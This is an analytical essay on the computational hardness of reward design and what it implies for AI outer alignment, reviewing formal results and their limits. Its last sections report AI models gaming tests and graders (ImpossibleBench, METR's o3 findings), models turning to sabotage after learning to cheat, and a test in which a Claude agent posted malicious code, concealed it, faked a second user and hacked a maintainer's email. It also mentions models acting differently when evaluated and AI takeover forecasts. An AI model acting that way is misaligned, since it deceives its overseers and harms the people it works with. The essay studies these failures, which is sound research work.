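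Their proof uses the subset-sum problem. Suppose a courier goes to one of three districts, with probabilities 6/16, 5/16 and 5/16, and uses either the front or the back door in each. The only way to use the front door with probability at least 10/16 and the back door with probability at least 6/16 is to choose the back in the first district and the front in the other two. In general, finding such a choice means finding numbers that add up to a given total. If policies may use both randomness and memory, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of thresholds. Delgrange and colleagues also report that integer programming handled deterministic policies in models with tens of thousands of states, so NP-completeness need not prevent a check in practice.

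Checking only deterministic policies can also give false reassurance. Suppose the garden's only gate opens onto a junction on the way to the goal. A robot with one fixed instruction per junction either passes the gate or keeps going back into the garden and never reaches the goal, so no near-optimal deterministic policy enters the garden. A robot that flips a coin at the junction can visit the garden and still reach the goal.

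The check is easy if every policy visits every state, for instance because the robot sometimes slips in a random direction. For each forbidden action, the designer forces the agent to take it in the state where it is forbidden and computes the best value the agent can still achieve. The reward works if this value is always at least ε below the optimal value. In the town with 30 junctions, this takes at most 90 computations. The check is also easy if all outcomes are certain, the agent starts in one place and no route can return to an earlier state. The network example is hard because the designer must work out whether the agent can pass through I without obstructing the rest of its route.

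### When the dynamics are uncertain

A designer may not know the transition probabilities exactly. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, study this problem in medicine, where a system recommends several treatments at each visit and the doctor and patient choose among them. They call a set of recommendations safe if every policy that follows it stays within a given loss of the optimum under every plausible model. Reward design needs the converse, that every near-optimal policy is acceptable. But a designer also needs to know whether the intended policy stays near-optimal when the model is slightly wrong.

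Checking whether recommendations are safe is easy if the model is known, because dynamic programming finds the worst policy that follows them. But if each transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval, certifying safety is coNP-hard, even if the rewards are known and the system recommends only one action per state.

The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Each member gets two uncertain probabilities, both of which stand for its group, with 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The value of a two-step route contains the product of its two probabilities, which makes it possible to build an environment where the policy's loss, in suitable units, has two parts:

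- Each member whose two probabilities agree adds one more than the number of links in the network.
- Each link between different groups adds 1.

The loss is linear in each probability, so it is largest when all of them are 0 or 1. The first part of the loss is weighted heavily enough to make each pair agree. For three members linked in a triangle, this part contributes 3 × 4 = 12. The best split cuts two of the three links, so the largest loss is 12 + 2 = 14. This exceeds a limit of 13.5, which shows that a cut of size 2 exists, but stays within a limit of 14.5, which shows that no cut of size 3 exists.

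Checking only the extreme values of the intervals can miss the largest loss. In a three-state example from Song and Marrero, the largest loss at any extreme point is about 1.43, but a point in between gives 1.63. They show that finding a violation amounts to solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Problems of this kind form a class that may be larger than NP.

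A fixed requirement, such as a value of at least 5 under every model, is easy to check because the designer can find the worst probabilities one action at a time. Song and Marrero's requirement is harder to check because a change in the probabilities affects both the policy and the optimum it is compared with.

Designers can still use quickly computed upper bounds on the loss, though these may reject some safe recommendations. In a study of blood pressure treatment, Song and Marrero allowed a loss of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. Their bounds certified alternative treatments for 93.6% of the roughly 32 million adults who had more than one admissible treatment.

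### Whether exclusion at the lowest cost lies above NP

Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding the smallest reward change that excludes all forbidden behaviour is NP-hard, but did not show whether the problem is in NP. The network derivation shows that it isn't, unless NP equals coNP. With a budget of zero, deciding whether a sufficient change exists is the same as deciding whether the original reward already works, which is coNP-complete. The budget does not have to be exactly zero. In the network with 100 points, the designer needs either no change or a change of at least 0.06, so any budget below 0.06 gives the same answer.

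The problem is no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For a fixed target policy, all the requirements are linear, so the smallest sufficient reward change can be written with a number of digits polynomial in the input size. The question is therefore whether there is a short reward change such that, for every policy, an easily checked condition holds.

It is not known whether the problem is among the hardest at that level. In the environments used in the exact-cover proof, choosing a target is hard, but checking is easy because the designer can compare each forbidden action with the permitted ones separately. The network derivation makes checking hard but leaves the designer nothing to choose. A proof of completeness would have to make both choosing and checking hard, as Gutierrez and colleagues' proof does for strong implementation in games.

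*Escape Sensing Games* (2024) studies a similar problem, in which a leader arranges targets to evade an opponent's sensors, which need time to recharge. Finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard even when the opponent's best response can be computed in linear time. It is also unknown whether the leader's problem is in NP, and the paper conjectures that it is not.

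## What the hardness results imply for outer alignment

Developers train AI systems such as language models on an objective, often a reward. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective whose optimisation produces the behaviour the designer wants. The hardness results suggest a pessimistic argument about it:

1. There are too many unwanted behaviours to list.
2. Finding incentives that exclude all of them is intractable in general.
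3. Any objective that a designer can find in practice therefore leaves some unwanted behaviour worth choosing.
4. A capable system trained on that objective will find this behaviour and adopt it.

Each step is partly true, but the steps don't fit together as well as they seem to. An obstacle is computational if it would disappear for a designer with a machine that instantly solves every problem in NP and at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the obstacle would remain, the designer lacks something else, usually information.

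### A list the designer doesn't have

The problem is knowing which behaviours are unwanted, not how many there are. In the town with 30 junctions, the designer can classify 206 trillion policies by marking items on a list of 90 exits, but has to know which exits to mark. If nobody has mentioned that one street is the only way into an ambulance bay, that street stays on the permitted list, and the machine will optimise the reward for the wrong list.

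The first two steps therefore describe different designers. Banihashem and colleagues' theorem applies to a designer who has a complete list of forbidden actions and the exact transition probabilities, and lacks only computing time. A designer without a list can't state the problem that the theorem proves hard. Knowing less doesn't make the task easier, but the difficulty it adds isn't NP-hardness, and a faster algorithm wouldn't reduce it.

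People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that this creates a paradox, because making a learned system safe takes comprehensive examples that only someone who already knew all the rules could provide. But people can label photographs of cats without being able to state the rules for recognising one, and a classifier trained on those labels also works on new photographs. Yao's argument does support the weaker conclusion that nobody can guarantee the classifier is right about every photograph. An agent rewarded for fooling the classifier has a reason to look for its mistakes.

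### The cheapest objective and any objective

The theorem is about the *smallest* change to an existing reward function, but someone training an AI system usually has no original rewards that must stay nearly intact. If the designer has a complete list of forbidden actions, large penalties are enough to deter them, or at least make them rare. The third step therefore doesn't follow from the second if the designer can penalise actions directly.

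The third step is more convincing if the designer can only score results. For example, a coding agent may earn its reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, regardless of how it passes them. This resembles the contract example in which no payment for success or failure could rule out gaming. Solving a linear program shows this almost instantly. The principal lacked information rather than computing power, and a later check supplied that information.

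### Worst cases and agents that look for them

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and general-purpose solvers often handle the instances that come up in practice. Yao argues that the worst case is still the right standard for advanced AI, because a powerful optimiser searches for edge cases and so turns every deployment into a worst case.

This reply confuses the worst case in a hardness theorem with the robot's search. The worst case is the town and list of forbidden exits for which incentives are hardest to design, while the robot searches for the best route through one particular town. Requiring *every* near-optimal policy to be acceptable already allows for a robot that finds the best-hidden route. A more capable robot makes it more important to meet this requirement, but it doesn't make incentives for an easy town hard to design.

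Yao's point applies more strongly to checking. Suppose the designer can't examine every policy and overlooks one bad route in a thousand. A robot that picked routes at random would rarely take it, but a good optimiser will take it every time if it earns the most. If a complete check follows, a designer can safely use a method that only usually finds a good reward. If the check is incomplete, the designer has to search for bad policies at least as well as the agent does.

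### What training produces

A well-known example of the last step is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets whenever they reappeared, and never finished the race.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that such cases don't show that trained systems generally pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot never enters the garden during training, it never learns to go there, even if the designer has mistakenly left a large reward there. An unwanted behaviour can therefore be optimal under the reward function but too unusual for the system to try during training.

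The hardness theorems are less worrying if trained systems aren't optimal, but it is inconsistent to dismiss them for that reason while relying on the guarantees for reward design, which cover only policies that are optimal or within ε of optimal. If training doesn't produce such policies, even a flawless reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the system may learn a habit that earned reward in training but does harm elsewhere. Systems that explore more widely are also more likely to find unwanted behaviour that earns reward.

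### Blocking or supervising actions

A designer doesn't have to deter an action that the agent can't take, such as going through a locked garden gate. Deleting every forbidden action from an MDP is trivial, whereas finding the smallest deterrent is NP-hard. However, the designer still needs a list of the forbidden actions. Deletion is also crude for a software agent, because a single action such as "run this command" may be able to either back up a database or erase it.

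Supervision needs less advance knowledge. A supervisor who reviews each command before it runs only has to recognise a harmful one when it appears, rather than assess all possible policies at once. This works only if the supervisor understands the commands and the agent behaves no worse when nobody is watching. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

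### How much a designer would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a pessimistic argument that doesn't depend on computational hardness. In its model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward.

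They compare the result with what an ignorant agent would achieve. A robot with untrained, random controls falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold V† somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold on average, the proxy r̂ must contain enough information about the designer's true reward r\*:

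$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent aiming for one specific outcome could bring it about. The number q is close to zero if optimising a random reward nearly always ends badly. The last factor measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability q.

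The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into a thousand groups and only one group, unknown in advance, will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the highest-ranked outcomes in most groups have to be acceptable. The designer therefore has to supply information about all thousand groups.

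If V† is ½ and both p and q are one in a billion, the bound is about 14 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. That is a lot for a person to write but little compared with the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger amount for a coding agent, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they count the raw data needed to describe each outcome.

The difference depends mainly on how much a judgement about one outcome reveals about others. The theorem assumes it reveals nothing. In an extension, the designer can judge whole categories of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption is doubtful. Two records of a power grid that differ only in the weather belong in the same category, but the weather determines which of them can occur. The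 category is then much easier to attain than either record, so the bound shrinks.

The imaginary solving machine wouldn't help here, since the theorem assumes no limit on anyone's computing power. Limiting how strongly the agent optimises would, because Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising a proxy gently enough can improve on the ignorant agent even if the proxy carries very little information. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reward training. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can usually patch any single failure once they know about it, and that a deployed model whose weights no longer change isn't explicitly optimising an objective of this kind.

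Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts communication instead. N agents, some of them human, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have to continue until their expected scores for every objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. For some objectives and initial beliefs, they need to exchange at least on the order of

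$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{bits}$$

even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable.

This formula alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Ignoring constant factors, one person and one AI system could agree on a million objectives to within 0.01 by exchanging about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. The amount becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is exponential, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective.

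A second bound grows with the number of states, D, multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. Suppose two agents discuss one objective and their initial beliefs are 0.1 apart. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, the agents must exchange about 430 million bits, and with 100 features they must exchange about 5 × 10²⁹. This bound applies only to agents that first reconcile their beliefs by a particular method and whose messages shift the odds gradually. Agents that can generalise from one state to similar ones might need far fewer bits.

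Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. One of the main supporting results is that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling need an enormous number of samples to notice a slight difference in their beliefs about a very rare state. But the agents in this model don't optimise a reward, so reward hacking follows only if something steers an agent towards the rare states that the samples missed. Nayebi's practical advice, which doesn't depend on this conclusion, is to agree on a small number of objectives and concentrate testing on the states where a failure would do the most damage.

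### Leaving the gaps to outside norms

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield question whether a designer should aim for a complete objective. No employment contract covers everything that might happen. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and someone leaves a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom and shared expectations supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such guidance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can work out what these norms require wherever their objective has a gap.

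This proposal challenges the assumptions in Marklund and colleagues' theorem that the designer's wishes are unrelated to what is attainable in the environment and that the proxy is fixed before the agent starts to learn. An agent that studies the world also finds laws, complaints, court rulings and novels, which contain information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest letting the agent keep learning the designer's preferences after deployment.

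But a system can know a norm without following it. Human workers have other reasons to follow norms, including their consciences, their colleagues and the risk of being sued. An AI system also needs a reason, and if that reason is another reward for appearing to comply, the designer again has to tell real compliance from a good imitation. Norms also conflict and leave room for interpretation, so a system can find loopholes in them. Relying on outside norms therefore makes the missing list of unwanted behaviours much less of a problem, but leaves open how to motivate the system to follow those norms.

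### Certifying a finished system

A designer who can't be sure of the objective might still inspect the system that training produced. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no inspection procedure can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- completeness: it never rejects an aligned one
- tractability: it runs in polynomial time

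A method for checking systems can have any two of three properties. It can be sound (it passes no bad systems), complete (it passes every good one) or fast. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that compute rough bounds on a network's output are sound and fast but fail to certify some good systems. Giving each system a score on a proxy measure is fast and can pass all the good ones, but it also passes some bad ones.

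Part of the argument relies on an established result, that checking a property of a neural network over all its inputs is NP-hard. The solving machine would remove this obstacle. (For systems that can run arbitrary programs without limit the question is undecidable, but Agarwal notes that deployed language models with fixed context windows don't strictly belong in this group.)

The other part is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. But this proof assumes that the inspector sees only the system's outputs, although Agarwal's definition gives the inspector the system itself. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An inspector who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The paper gives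 θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 as examples of an aligned and a misaligned system, and even an inspector who can't read θ can tell these two apart by trying the input 0.05.

Agarwal also used a network with 32 hidden units to test a method based on rough bounds. The method certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to behave safely. Exact solvers can handle a network this small, so the result is better evidence of the limits of rough bounds than of a barrier that no method could overcome.

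Yao proves that verification is coNP-complete if the tolerated error rate is below 2^(−m) for a system with m input bits, which amounts to tolerating no errors. Larger tolerances are easier to test. If a system passes 459 random tests without a failure, the designer can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 1%. For an error rate of one in a billion, which Yao considers necessary for high-impact systems, the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion tests, a large number but one that does not grow exponentially with m. The more serious limitation is that random tests cover only the kinds of input they sample, and an agent or an attacker may seek out others.

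Yao's proof contradicts its own conclusion that safe policies have measure zero, which would mean that a random choice of network weights never produces one. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin, its distance from unsafe behaviour, changes continuously with its weights. If a network's margin is larger than required, any small enough change to its weights therefore leaves it safe, so the safe networks fill a region of positive size. Random sampling also found safe policies in Yao's experiment, where 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

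### Reward gaming in current models

Recent tests show that AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them. One example Marklund and colleagues cite is *ImpossibleBench* (2026), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, which gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the agents brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced their performance on ordinary tasks.

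METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, found a similar pattern in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the difference partly to the model being able to see the full scoring code in the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

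Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports what can happen when a model learns such tricks during training. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. It learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users in situations unrelated to the original tasks. Preventing the cheating fixed the problem, as did more varied safety training. For a third fix, the researchers left the reward unchanged but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. This fits Turner's argument, since the same rewards had different effects depending on what the model learned from them.

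These failures come from faulty specification and weak checking. No developer in these cases knew exactly which behaviours to exclude but lacked the computing time to find a suitable reward. Once developers noticed the cheating, they had practical fixes that didn't require solving a hard search problem. The evidence supports the claim that capable systems find the loopholes designers leave, but it doesn't show that computational hardness is why designers leave them.

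A more serious incident in 2026 is harder to attribute to a faulty reward. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done, invented a second user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. An agent that hides its actions probably has some idea that people would object. If so, it mainly lacked a reason to follow the norm, rather than knowledge of it.

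Christiano discussed this incident in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Field, the concern is that this training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

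According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. This is one well-informed researcher's forecast, and it concerns the quality of supervision more than the difficulty of computing rewards.

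Computational hardness may still become important for supervision. A reviewer can quickly confirm a hidden flaw in 100,000 lines of code if someone points to the right line, but may search for a long time without finding it. Checking that the code has no flaws therefore has the pattern of a coNP problem. The less of a system's work people can follow for themselves, the more their grading depends on this kind of search.
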